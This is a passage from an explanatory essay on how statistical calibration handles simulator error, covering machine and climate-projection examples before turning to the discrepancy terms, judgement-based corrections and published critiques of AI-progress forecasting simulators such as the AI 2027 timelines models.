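O'Hagan judges the prediction at an effort of 6 acceptable because its interval is wide, but warns that predictions get worse at larger efforts. The real machine's output levels off below 13 units, while the simulator's grows without limit. At an effort of 40, the real machine does 8.7 units of work and the simulator, with β at 0.57, gives 23. The prior standard deviation of δ is the same at 40 as at 6.

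### Prior knowledge of sign and slope

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then gave δ a more realistic prior. They required δ to be zero at zero effort, to have zero slope there, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could justify each requirement without data, because a machine at rest does no work, β is by definition the slope at the origin, and more work is lost to friction as effort rises. With this prior, the analysis recovered the true β.

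Such vague knowledge is so effective because it limits β from both sides. If δ is never positive, βx is never less than the real output, so β must be at least ζ(x)/x at every effort. At an effort of 0.1 that ratio is 0.647, which rules out 0.57. The zero slope of δ at the origin rules out values of β far above 0.65, because δ would then have to fall immediately to fit the data near the origin.

The improvement depends on the prior knowledge being correct. O'Hagan warns that estimates of physical parameters will stay biased unless the real discrepancy is of the kind the prior describes. He says extrapolation also requires good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging". Knowing that δ is falling at an effort of 1.5 tells us little about how far it has fallen at an effort of 6.

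### Defining the parameter as the best fit

Other statisticians avoid the problem by choosing a definition of θ that data can determine. Wong and colleagues define θ as the value that minimizes the squared gap between simulator and reality, an approach known as L2 calibration. They first estimate θ by least squares, then fit a smooth curve to the remaining differences between simulator and data. To get intervals, they resample the residuals many times and repeat both steps each time.

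Their least-squares step, applied to the simple machine, is the regression that O'Hagan ran without δ, and it gives the same 0.571. This is now a good estimate because the target has changed from 0.65 to 0.565, the limiting value in the table for efforts from 0.1 to 4. The curve through the misfits then corrects predictions inside that range.

Plumlee keeps the Bayesian approach but makes the prior on δ consistent with the definition of θ. If θ minimises the squared gap, the derivative of that gap must be zero at θ, and therefore

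$$\int \frac{\partial \eta(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\,\delta(x)\,dx = 0$$

In mathematical terms, δ is orthogonal to the simulator's gradient g(x) = ∂η/∂θ. An ordinary Gaussian process ignores this condition. Plumlee imposes it by replacing the covariance function r(x, x′) with

$$r_\theta(x,x') = r(x,x') - h(x)^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}h(x')$$

where

$$h(x)=\int g(u)\,r(x,u)\,du,\qquad H=\iint g(u)\,g(u')^{\mathsf T}\,r(u,u')\,du\,du'$$

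This is the covariance that remains after conditioning on the integral being zero. It removes much of the overlap between what δ can explain and what a change in θ can explain, which narrows the posterior for θ. In the ball example with eight observations, the ordinary prior left a wide spread of simulator curves even when the noise was small, while the orthogonal prior gave curves that were hard to distinguish from the true path.

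However, the posterior narrows around the best-fitting value rather than the physical one. For the simple machine, the gradient is x, so xδ(x) must integrate to zero. At the true efficiency, δ is negative at every effort above zero, so the integral can't be zero and the orthogonal prior excludes the correct β.

The best-fitting value depends on the measure of fit as well as on the range of conditions. In another of Plumlee's examples, the simulator is θx and reality is 4x + x sin 5x, for x between 0 and 1. Minimising the squared gap gives θ of about 3.6, and minimising the gaps in both level and slope gives about 3.2. The slope at the origin, which defined the parameter physically for the simple machine, is 4. Plumlee regards the parameter as an artefact of reality, the simulator and the chosen measure of fit, and doesn't claim to recover a physical constant. That is reasonable if the aim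 is only to predict within the range of the data.

### Splitting the discrepancy

Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, go after the physical value itself. They treat the discrepancy as a function of both the conditions and the parameter setting, and split it into

$$\delta(x,\theta)=\alpha(x)+b(x)\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

where θ* is the true physical value. The intrinsic discrepancy α(x) remains when the simulator runs at the true value. The other term is the error from running it at a wrong value. They prove that data can determine θ* if the analyst fixes the integral of α over the range of conditions in advance, at some constant c, and if a wrong θ shifts the simulator's average output. If c is unknown, the confounding returns, since a different θ* can be offset by a different α and c.

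For the simple machine the constraint reduces to a short formula:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{average work}-\text{average of }\alpha}{\text{average effort}}$$

For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the average effort is 2.05 and the average work is 1.18. Li and Xiong's default for an analyst with no information about α is to set its average to zero, which gives a β of about 0.57. To get 0.65, the analyst would have to know beforehand that friction reduces work by 0.15 units on average, and an error of 0.1 in that figure would change β by 0.05.

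They suggest two ways to improve on the default. The analyst can choose c from physical knowledge, such as the fact that air resistance slows a falling ball, or set the average of α to zero only over conditions where the simulator is known to be nearly right. Using efforts from 0.1 to 0.5 as those conditions would give a β of 0.64. The analyst supplies the missing information either way. They acknowledge that different constraints define θ* differently, and that θ* need not be the true value.

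### An attempt at extrapolation

Li and Xiong (2026) build on this split in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (this is the same Xiong, but a different Li). They add a remainder to cover cases where the discrepancy doesn't change linearly with θ. The remainder is the squared distance between θ and θ* times an unknown function that averages to zero. They also put priors on all the parts so that the method produces intervals. They claim that recovering the physical parameters makes extrapolation reliable.

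In their first simulation reality is 2.5x + sin 2πx, the true θ is 2.5, and the simulator has the right linear term plus a spurious one. They repeated the fit 50 times, with observations at x between 0 and 1. The typical (root-mean-square) errors in θ were:

| Method | 11 observations | 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| L2 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Split discrepancy | 0.062 | 0.028 |
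| Split discrepancy with remainder | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Least squares with δ known exactly | 0.051 | 0.022 |

The last row is calculated from their noise level, not taken from their results, and gives the error that noise alone would cause in a straightforward fit with the discrepancy already known. The new method's error is a fifth of that with 11 observations and doesn't fall with 61, so the observations alone can't explain its accuracy. One possible source is the test setup. The prior for θ runs from 1.5 to 3.5, with the true value exactly in the middle, and the simulator's spurious term is symmetric around the same value. The true value is also at the midpoint of the prior in all their other simulations. A true value near the edge of the prior would have made the test more convincing.

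Their check on the constant c supports the same conclusion. In a simulation with a true θ of 2 and a correct c of about −0.37, they tried values of c from −1 to 1. The 2022 method's estimate changed considerably, while the new method's estimate stayed near 2, which they interpret as robustness. But under the constraint, setting c to 1 should have moved the estimate to about 1.3. If it stayed near 2, something other than the constraint was keeping it there.

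They also fitted the first simulation on x from 0 to 1 and predicted from −1 to 2, and the new method's predictions were closer to reality than L2's. The real discrepancy keeps oscillating around zero outside the data, so a δ that returns to zero is a good guess. Extrapolation would be harder for the simple machine, because once δ has returned to zero, the model predicts 3.9 instead of 3.0 at an effort of 6, even with a perfect β.

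The test on industrial data concerns multilayer mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making computer chips. The mirrors lose reflectance when heated, and experiments at high temperature are expensive and damage the samples. Li and Xiong had 100 measurements taken between 250 and 500 degrees. They fitted five methods to the measurements at 400 degrees or below and used them to predict the rest. Their simulator gives a reflectance of at most 0.68.

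| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Plumlee's orthogonal prior | 0.023 | 60% |
| A Bayesian version of L2 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Split discrepancy, Bayesian version | 0.028 | 100% |
| Split discrepancy with remainder | 0.011 | 100% |

The orthogonal and L2 methods gave concentrated posteriors for the two physical parameters, but the orthogonal method's intervals missed 40% of the high-temperature measurements and the L2 method's missed all of them. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left both parameters almost undetermined, yet its nominal 90% intervals had the best coverage. A narrow posterior for θ is therefore evidently not evidence that a forecast outside the data is reliable.

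The new method had by far the smallest error, which is encouraging, but the result comes from one split of one data set, and the researchers modified the data before publication because the company that supplied them required confidentiality. Nobody knows the true parameters, so the result can't confirm that the method recovered them. The method also used the default constraint, which assumes that the simulator is right on average below 400 degrees when run at the true parameter values. The simulator omits, among other things, abrupt structural changes as stress is released, and a change that began at 450 degrees would not have shown in the fitted data.

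### Assumptions beyond the last observation

Suppose an analyst of the simple machine had solved every problem inside the data, and knew both the true efficiency and the exact output at every effort up to 4. The discrepancy at 4 is then −0.43. What the analyst can conclude about an effort of 6 still depends on what else they are willing to assume:

| Assumption about δ between efforts 4 and 6 | Limit on the work done at effort 6 |
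|---|---|
| It stays negative | Below 3.90 |
| It also keeps falling | Below 3.47 |
| It falls at least as fast as it did at 4 | At most 3.07 |

The real value, 3.0, satisfies all three. A lower limit needs a further assumption. For instance, if more effort never produces less work, the value is at least 2.17. The tightest limit, 3.07, does not depend on finding the true parameter. It would be the same for any β, because it comes from extending the real curve in a straight line from its level and slope at 4.

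None of these assumptions can be checked against data from efforts below 4. They come from knowing how friction behaves, and anyone who has worked with machines would accept them. A modeller of AI progress has less knowledge of this kind. An unmodelled shortage of investment would make δ negative and unmodelled automation of research would make it positive, so even the sign of the discrepancy is a matter of judgement.

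## How climate projections estimate and report model error

Climate scientists also have no data from the future, but research institutes in several countries have built their own climate models, each of which can compute a climate for the 2080s. Scientists can therefore use the difference between one model and another as a proxy for the unknown difference between the model and reality, even for future dates. The official UK Climate Projections of 2009 (UKCP09) applied this idea.

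*UK Climate Projections Science Report* (Murphy, Sexton and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, produced its projections. The projections give probabilities for changes in temperature, rainfall and other quantities for 25 km squares, up to the end of the century. For example, under medium emissions, summers in parts of southern England are projected to be 4.2°C warmer in the 2080s than in 1961–1990, with an 80% interval from 2.2 to 6.8°C. The Met Office made a separate set of projections for each of three emissions scenarios, and it did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Each interval is therefore conditional on emissions, but it includes an allowance for model inadequacy.

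### One model in 280 versions

The Met Office started with HadSM3, a version of its global model that runs faster because it has a simplified ocean. The atmospheric part has 100 or more parameters for processes too small for the model's 300 km grid, such as cloud formation. Experts picked the 31 they thought mattered most and gave a plausible range for each. The modellers then ran 280 versions of HadSM3 with different settings, each once under recent conditions and once with doubled carbon dioxide. An emulator estimated the results for settings in between.

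These runs cover parameter uncertainty. They can't show what would happen with a finer grid or a different theory of clouds, because all 280 versions use the same equations.

### Rival models as stand-ins for reality

The equation is the one from Kennedy and O'Hagan, with ρ set to 1. Let y be a long list of quantities that describe the real climate, some past (y_h) and some future (y_f), and let θ* be the best settings of HadSM3. Then

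$$y_h=\eta_h(\theta^*)+\delta_h,\qquad y_f=\eta_f(\theta^*)+\delta_f$$

Observations provide some information about δ_h but none about δ_f. To estimate both, the Met Office took 12 models, nearly all from other institutes, and treated each in turn as if it were the real climate. For rival model j, with output y_j, the modellers searched for the settings θ_j at which HadSM3 came closest to it, and recorded what was left over:

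$$\delta_j=y_j-\eta(\theta_j)$$

Four runs of each search, from random starting points, gave 48 estimates of δ. Their mean and covariances, adjusted for natural variability, defined a normal distribution for δ.

The search compared global patterns of many climate variables, both for the recent past and for the response to doubled carbon dioxide. If it had compared only UK temperatures, it could have found settings at which several errors happened to cancel, as a gravity of 6.5 made up for the missing air resistance in the falling-ball example. The estimate of δ for UK temperature would then have been too small.

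The covariances between δ_h and δ_f are especially useful because they provide an estimate of the correlation that was guessed in the hypothetical AI forecast. They can be estimated because each rival climate model simulates both past and future climate.

The final ingredient is the observed climate, z. The modellers combined everything with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(y_f\mid z)\;\propto\;\int p(y_f\mid z,\theta)\;p(z\mid\theta)\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

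Here p(θ) is the prior on the settings, flat over the middle 75% of each expert's range and falling to zero at the ends. The weight p(z | θ) is high for settings that reproduce the observed climate well, and δ_h makes it less sensitive to quantities that HadSM3 simulates badly at any setting. The remaining factor is the forecast for given settings. The mean of δ_f shifts this forecast, and the variance of δ_f widens it.

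The steps so far gave probabilities, on a 300 km grid, for the climate after it has fully adjusted to doubled carbon dioxide. Further steps, each with its own error term, converted these to changes over time on a 25 km grid and added uncertainty about how much carbon plants and soils will absorb.

### How much the term changed the ranges

For monthly temperatures over the UK, the mean of the discrepancy term δ usually moved the forecast by less than half a degree. The largest shift was for Scotland in March. HadSM3 was too cold there in the present climate, so it had too much snow to melt when carbon dioxide doubled and it overestimated the warming. The snow effect was weaker in the other models, so the discrepancy term lowered the forecast. Together with smaller shifts from the other steps, this left a probability of about 15% that the warming would be smaller than any of the models had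 simulated. Murphy and colleagues thought the correction was in the right direction but were uneasy about its size. They write that if corrections this large had been typical, they would have found it hard to justify publishing probabilities for temperature.

Parameter uncertainty contributed most to the spread of the forecasts for Wales in 2070–2099, at 22 to 31%. The other sources of uncertainty, including structural error (model inadequacy), typically contributed 12 to 27% each.

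The modellers also ran six sensitivity tests. They doubled the variance of δ_f in one and halved it in another. In the other four, they dropped two low-resolution rival models, changed the prior on the parameters in two ways, and used fewer patterns of past climate for the weighting.

| Change in Wales by 2070–2099 | UKCP09's 80% interval | Lowest and highest ends in any test |
|---|---|---|
| Summer temperature | 2.4 to 6.3°C | 2.1 to 6.8°C |
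| Winter temperature | 1.8 to 4.2°C | 1.7 to 4.3°C |
| Summer rain and snow | −51% to 0% | −55% to +4% |
| Winter rain and snow | +8% to +47% | +6% to +54% |

If the variances add, these results imply that δ_f widened the summer temperature range by no more than about a third. The range is 3.9 degrees wide, and doubling the variance of δ_f made it at most 4.7 degrees wide. Removing δ_f altogether would therefore have left a range at least 2.9 degrees wide.

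The discrepancy term also helped the Met Office decide which probabilities not to publish. For one quantity, the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface, two rival models often gave values at or beyond the edge of the range of all 280 HadSM3 runs. The variance of δ became so large that the forecast gave a substantial probability to a decrease that no model had simulated. The Met Office therefore published no probabilities for that quantity.

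### Errors that all models share

Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013) argue in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* that planners should not rely on these probabilities. Among other things, they criticise what they call the proxy assumption, that differences between models are a good substitute for the difference between a model and the world. This assumption fails if the models share errors, and they certainly share some. For example, they all run on similar computers, which limits how finely they can represent mountains and clouds.

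A little algebra shows why shared errors are so damaging. Suppose each model's output is the real value y, plus an error c that all models share, plus an error e of its own. With the parameters held fixed for simplicity,

$$\eta=y+c+e_0,\qquad y_j=y+c+e_j$$

$$y-\eta=-c-e_0,\qquad y_j-\eta=e_j-e_0$$

In the second line, the left-hand quantity is the true discrepancy and the right-hand quantity is the estimate from rival j. The shared error, c, cancels out of the estimate. Averaging over 12 rivals therefore corrects most of e_0, the model's own error, but none of c. The stated interval depends only on how much the rivals differ from one another.

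In an invented example, each model's own error has a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the modeller corrects the forecast with the mean of 12 rivals:

| Standard deviation of the shared error | Stated 80% interval | Standard deviation of the forecast's actual error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.64°C | 0.14°C | Over 99% |
| 0.5°C | ±0.64°C | 0.52°C | 78% |
| 1.0°C | ±0.64°C | 1.01°C | 47% |

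If the models' errors are independent, the method's interval is far too wide. The interval is about right when the shared error is as large as each model's own error, and too narrow when the shared error is larger. The stated interval is the same in every row, so readers can't tell from the models' outputs which row applies.

Murphy and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem. Averaging several models brings the result closer to the observed climate, which they cite as evidence that model errors are partly independent. But they also report errors that the models share, such as too few of the stationary high-pressure systems that settle over Europe in winter, and they call their estimate of δ a "likely lower bound". They add that a poor model among the 12 rivals would make δ too large, because they counted all 12 as equally credible.

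Murphy and colleagues could check the size of δ for the past against the real climate, where a shared error would show up. At the settings that best matched observations, the squared errors averaged about 0.3 of what the stated variances implied, so δ_h was, if anything, too large. This is only partly reassuring about the past, because modellers tune climate models to some features of the observed climate. The check does not directly test δ_f. Murphy and colleagues assume that future projections have no large shared bias, but they describe this assumption as untestable and see no obvious basis for estimating how large such a bias might be.

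Frigg and colleagues reply that a lower bound on the error isn't enough for someone deciding how high to build a flood barrier. They worry most that the whole distribution may be in the wrong place, which a modest widening would not fix. In a longer paper, *An Assessment of the Foundational Assumptions in High-Resolution Climate Projections*, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth compare the method to predicting Mercury's orbit with Newtonian models. Newton's theory gets that orbit slightly wrong, and no comparison among Newtonian models would reveal the error.

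### Extrapolating with a nonlinear model

Their other main objection is to the assumption that HadSM3, at its best settings, is close enough to the real climate for an added correction to make sense. They cite several large errors. The models' average global temperatures for the twentieth century differ by as much as 3°C. In an earlier Met Office study of 53 versions of HadSM3, the simulated values of 32 climate variables were on average five to eight standard deviations from the observations.

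Errors of this size don't by themselves refute the method, since a discrepancy term is meant to represent them. UKCP09 also forecasts changes, so a constant offset cancels out. But the snow in Scotland shows that an offset can matter, because a model that starts too cold also warms by the wrong amount. Comparison with the rival models revealed that error only because they didn't share it.

Frigg and colleagues would not trust a climate forecast just because the model behind it is very accurate. They point out that climate models are nonlinear, and that in nonlinear models assumptions close to the truth can still lead to outputs far from it. A small error in the equations may have little effect over a decade and a large one over a century. Their conditions for trusting a forecast include evidence for the date up to which it is reliable and for a later date after which it should not be expected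 to be reliable.

Murphy and colleagues offer some evidence against a large failure of this kind. They compared their results with a method that relies less on the details of the models. It takes the warming that a model simulates for the twentieth century, finds the range of factors by which one must multiply it to match the observations, and applies the same factors to the model's future warming. For annual temperature in northern Europe, UKCP09 gave a slightly lower central forecast and a slightly wider range. (Both methods left out uncertainty about the carbon cycle for this comparison.)

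The agreement is useful but limited. The scaling method used 17 runs of a closely related Met Office model and assumes that a model wrong by some factor in the past will be wrong by the same factor in the future. If the climate responds in a new way at higher temperatures, both methods could miss it. The comparison also covers only temperature over a very large region, whereas the projections include rainfall on 25 km squares.

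### Subtracting a model from the world

Frigg and colleagues also doubt, mostly in their notes, that the difference y − η is well defined. A model's state is a set of numbers on a coarse grid, for a planet with smoothed mountains, and the real atmosphere is a different type of object. There may also be no single best setting θ*, because the settings that are best for temperature may not be best for rainfall.

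In practice the Met Office takes the difference between summaries of the model and of the world, such as average winter rainfall over a grid square. This works if the summary means the same thing in both. The models define soil moisture in slightly different ways, so the modellers could not calculate a discrepancy and published no probabilities for it. A forecaster could have the same problem when comparing a benchmark score with a variable called "research ability" in a simulator of AI progress.

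### What readers were told

The Met Office scientists published their caveats. *Probabilistic projections for 21st century European climate* (Harris, Collins and colleagues, 2010) applies the same method to Europe without the 25 km detail. It explains that the probabilities measure the weight of evidence for a one-off event, so nobody can check them over repeated trials. Murphy and colleagues also say that the probabilities depend on the method and its assumptions, and are very likely to change as models improve.

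Frigg and colleagues object that these warnings have too little effect on how people use the numbers. The technical chapters present δ as a lower bound, but UKCP09 also came with worked examples, for problems such as flood management and overheating in buildings, that use the probabilities as ordinary inputs to a decision. A planner could follow the examples without learning that the interval might be too narrow. Frigg and colleagues don't blame only the scientists, since the project had promised local probabilities before anyone had published a workable way to produce them.

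### The IPCC's use of judgement

For global temperature late in the 21st century, the Fifth Assessment Report (2013) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the models' results. That range would have a probability of 90% if the models were a fair sample of the possibilities. The report allowed for model error by calling the range only "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%, because the spread of the models leaves out some uncertainties.

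In one intermediate emissions scenario, the range was 1.1 to 2.6°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. If the errors are normal and the downgrade lowers the probability of this range from 90% to exactly 66%, the standard deviation rises from 0.46 to 0.79°C and the 90% interval widens to 0.6 to 3.1°C. The implied discrepancy term δ has a standard deviation of √(0.79² − 0.46²) = 0.64°C, which is larger than the models' own standard deviation. This is an upper limit, because "likely" also covers probabilities above 66%.

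The spread of the models already reflects the errors that differ between them, so the downgrade is mainly a judgement about c, the error they share, which the UKCP09 method cannot estimate. The downgrade is easy to apply and explain, but it doesn't move the centre of the range, and the 66% figure doesn't come from a calculation.

Some of the newest climate models warmed faster than other evidence made plausible, so their raw spread was a poor guide to global temperature. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) therefore combined the models with observed warming and a separate assessment of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. It called the resulting 5–95% ranges "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%. For an intermediate scenario, the range was 2.1 to 3.5°C above the 1850–1900 level. Unlike the previous report, the Sixth Assessment Report did not need to downgrade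 the probability attached to these ranges, because they drew on evidence from outside the models.

### What the method requires

To estimate δ from rival simulators, as the Met Office did, a forecaster needs several simulators that can run under the same conditions and produce the same quantities. Their errors also have to be at least partly independent. Murphy and colleagues had 14 usable models but dropped two because statistical tests showed each was too similar to another model from the same institute.

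Five trend lines that different forecasters fitted to METR's time horizons would fail this requirement. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work, all five lines share the same error, so the differences between them don't reflect it.

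## Simulators of AI progress and their corrections by judgement

Unlike those trend lines, simulators of AI progress have mechanisms, but they also have many parameters that nobody has measured. Their builders draw the parameter values at random and mostly use judgement to account for whatever the rules omit. Only a few simulators exist, and the later ones borrow heavily from the earlier ones, so forecasters can't estimate δ from the differences between them the way the Met Office did.

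### From inputs to a distribution of dates

Most of these simulators track effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, effective compute doubles. A common simplified form is

$$E=A\,C,\qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where E is effective compute, C is the physical compute that goes into training, A is the efficiency of the software and R is research effort. The constant k sets the overall pace, the exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Research effort includes work that AI systems do, so a rise in E can raise R, which raises A and then E again.

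The modeller also chooses a threshold, the level of effective compute at which the capability arrives. In each run, the computer draws a value for each uncertain parameter, steps the equations forward and records the date at which E crosses the threshold. The dates from several thousand runs form a distribution, and its 10th and 90th percentiles give an 80% interval. This interval is conditional on the equations, which are the same in every run.

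### Thresholds from biology

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" set the threshold at the compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Her median for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, announced a later simulator. Biology supports several very different estimates of the threshold, so Cotra weighted each one and reserved some probability for all of them being wrong.

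A reserve of this kind guards against overconfidence about distant dates, but it does almost nothing for the central estimate or for the possibility that progress will be faster than the simulator predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% of the probability to a simulator's dates and reserves 10% for dates later than any of them. The median moves only to the simulator's 56th percentile (0.5/0.9). The 90th percentile becomes the latest date in any run, so the 80% interval in effect loses its upper end.

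Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch, keep Cotra's method of setting the threshold and add the automation of research. Both divide the development of AI software and hardware into many tasks. The modeller estimates the gap in effective compute between automating a fifth of the tasks and automating all of them. Research effort depends on the share of tasks that AI systems can do, the compute for running those systems and the compute for experiments. Different parameter settings change the threshold, the gap between partial and full automation, and the returns to research, but not the division into tasks or the growth equation.

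Davidson's settings gave 2040 for general AI, and GATE's median parameters give 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that neither team presents its model as a good guide to what happens after full automation. Limiting the claim to the period before full automation is a reasonable way to handle model inadequacy, but it helps only readers who respect the limit.

### Drawing the shape of the curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supports the scenario's dates with two simulators. Both forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task at an AI company 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every engineer on staff. The forecasts assume no large catastrophe,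 slowdown by governments or companies, or serious disruption of supply chains.

The simpler simulator extends METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. The starting horizon is 15 minutes in every run. Lifland's central values are a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9) and a required horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours (one month to 1,200 years). Each run also draws a shape. With constant doubling times, n doublings take nT months, where T is the first doubling time. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, they take

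$$T\,\frac{1-r^{\,n}}{1-r}$$

Lifland gave 45% to constant doubling times, 45% to r = 0.9 and 10% to r = 1.1. Getting from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes about 16.3 doublings, so his central values imply:

| Each doubling takes | Weight | Horizon after one year | Time to reach 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 10% | 84 minutes | 14 years |
| The same time | 45% | 95 minutes | 6.1 years |
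| 10% less than the last | 45% | 115 minutes | 3.1 years |

(The simulator then shortens these times to allow for AI systems speeding up research, and makes smaller adjustments for cost, speed and the lead of unreleased models over public ones.)

After a year, the three curves are still so close that measurement error can hide the differences between them, but they reach the required horizon eleven years apart. Drawing the shape at random therefore includes some of the uncertainty about the model's form in the interval, unlike the straight trend line in the invented forecast. The interval still covers only the listed shapes. The horizon keeps growing in all three, and the 10% was a fixed number until Lifland gave it a range in May.

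The shape also affects how much other disagreements matter. Jurkovic's central value for the required horizon was 1.5 months of work, about 1/80 of Lifland's. This lower value brings the date forward by more than two years if doubling times are constant, but by only eight months if they shrink, because the last doublings then take so little time.

### A gap for unknown unknowns

The second simulator starts from a forecast of when AI systems will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling to past scores, and the curve put that date in 2026. They used the curve only as a guide. Lifland thought the fit understated the uncertainty, so he drew the date from an interval from September 2025 to January 2031.

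Several gaps then separate success on RE-Bench from a superhuman coder, including handling large codebases, working without automatic feedback and becoming fast and cheap enough. Each gap is measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation draws the sizes with a positive correlation, so a run with one large gap tends to have others. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to 42.5 months.

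The last gap, "other task difficulty gaps", represents unknown unknowns. Lifland gave it a median of 5.5 months, with an 80% interval from 1 to 30. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, who supplied their own values, gave it 14.7 months, about a fifth of the sum of their medians. The gap is an uncertain quantity inside the equations that represents what the modellers left out. It is the closest thing to a discrepancy term in either Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up or the announcement of the December 2025 model.

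The term is still narrow. Its draws come from a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values, so it can delay the superhuman coder but never bring it forward. It covers missing skills, not errors in the other equations. For example, if the simulator overestimates how much AI speeds up research, it shortens this gap too much, along with all the others.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep finding new gaps after AI systems cross the old ones. A participant replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, but accepts the warning from cases like chess, which people once thought would require general intelligence. If the objection is right, 5.5 months is too small, but neither side offers a way to estimate a better number.

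### Personal forecasts beside the model's output

All the forecasters published an overall forecast next to the simulated ones. The April 2025 medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets, were:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon simulator | RE-Bench simulator | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
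| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall forecasts look like total intervals, but they are inconsistent with adding an independent error to a simulator's output. Such an error could only widen the range, but Jurkovic's overall interval is five years narrower than the one from his RE-Bench simulator. He may have given weight to the other simulator, whose interval had an upper end of 2033. Readers can't reconstruct the calculation because there was no formula.

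The adjustments also combine corrections for errors in the simulators with corrections for events outside their assumptions. FutureSearch moved its median about a year later, and *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* (2025) gives the main reasons: governments might intervene, a geopolitical crisis such as an invasion of Taiwan might interrupt progress, and leading companies might stumble or choose other priorities. The simulators exclude the first two by assumption, so even a simulator that was perfect under its own assumptions could need correcting for them.

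The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model merged the two simulators and described the research process in more detail. The headline milestone became the Automated Coder, a system that can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. The runs differ in values such as the required time horizon, how quickly doublings get easier, and how quickly AI systems improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Only some of these values rest on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Every run uses the same equations, which treat progress in training data as proportional to progress in algorithms and leave out the automation of chip design and manufacture.

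Lifland again moved his forecast later than the simulator's. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for possible data shortages. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Measured from the end of 2025, the median wait grew by about a third, from roughly five years to six and a half, and the 90th percentile grew from 36 years to 59. Lengthening every wait by a third would have raised the 90th percentile to only about 48 years. The remaining 11 years or so are added spread, so his implied δ has both a mean and a variance.

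Daniel Kokotajlo, the other forecaster, kept the simulator's median and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% probability that general AI will arrive by the end of 2026 and a 6% probability that it will still not exist in 2050. In effect, his δ has a mean of zero. The two forecasters work together on the same simulator but disagree about whether its error is more likely to be in one direction than the other.

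Lifland corrected a different output in the opposite direction. The simulator gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years, and he raised it to 60%, largely because the equations omit automated hardware production, which could speed up progress. Saying only that "the model is probably too fast" would therefore have misrepresented his view.

Widening is especially important at the far end of these forecasts. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. METR's series went back to 2019, so by that rule the extrapolation was reasonable until about 2032, but the simulation runs into the 2050s and beyond. The modellers accept that a large departure from the model becomes more likely the further they extrapolate, but they allow for this only in their personal forecasts, if at all.

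### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the April simulators. The modellers' fullest reply was *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), published in December. They reject most of the criticisms but acknowledge several errors, and paid titotal $500 for finding them.

The most consequential error concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimated a multiplier of about 1.1 for early 2025 and 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder. He meant the code to interpolate the multiplier's excess over 1 between these points, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead interpolated the multiplier itself, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, so the simulator had AI accelerating research much too early.

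titotal exposed the problem with a backcast, running the simulator backwards from 2025 and comparing the result with the past. Going backwards, the multiplier in the code falls below 1, as if AI tools had once made research slower than having no tools at all. Correcting this one line moves the median later by nine months. Thousands of random draws could not have revealed it, because every draw used the same line.

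The backcast of the accelerating curve also fitted past time horizons badly. With the correction it fits well, though the modellers call this largely luck, since they had not tried a backcast before publishing. The curve with constant doubling times now fits the early data worse. The modellers don't think either result should count for much, because the measurements are few and noisy and the trend could change. That is fair, but it means the weights on the three curve shapes depend mainly on conceptual arguments.

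The modellers' main argument for acceleration is that an AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If such systems ever arrive, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. In the *Response*, the modellers say they should have given acceleration a probability above 45%. The argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins, and they acknowledge that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before such systems arrive.

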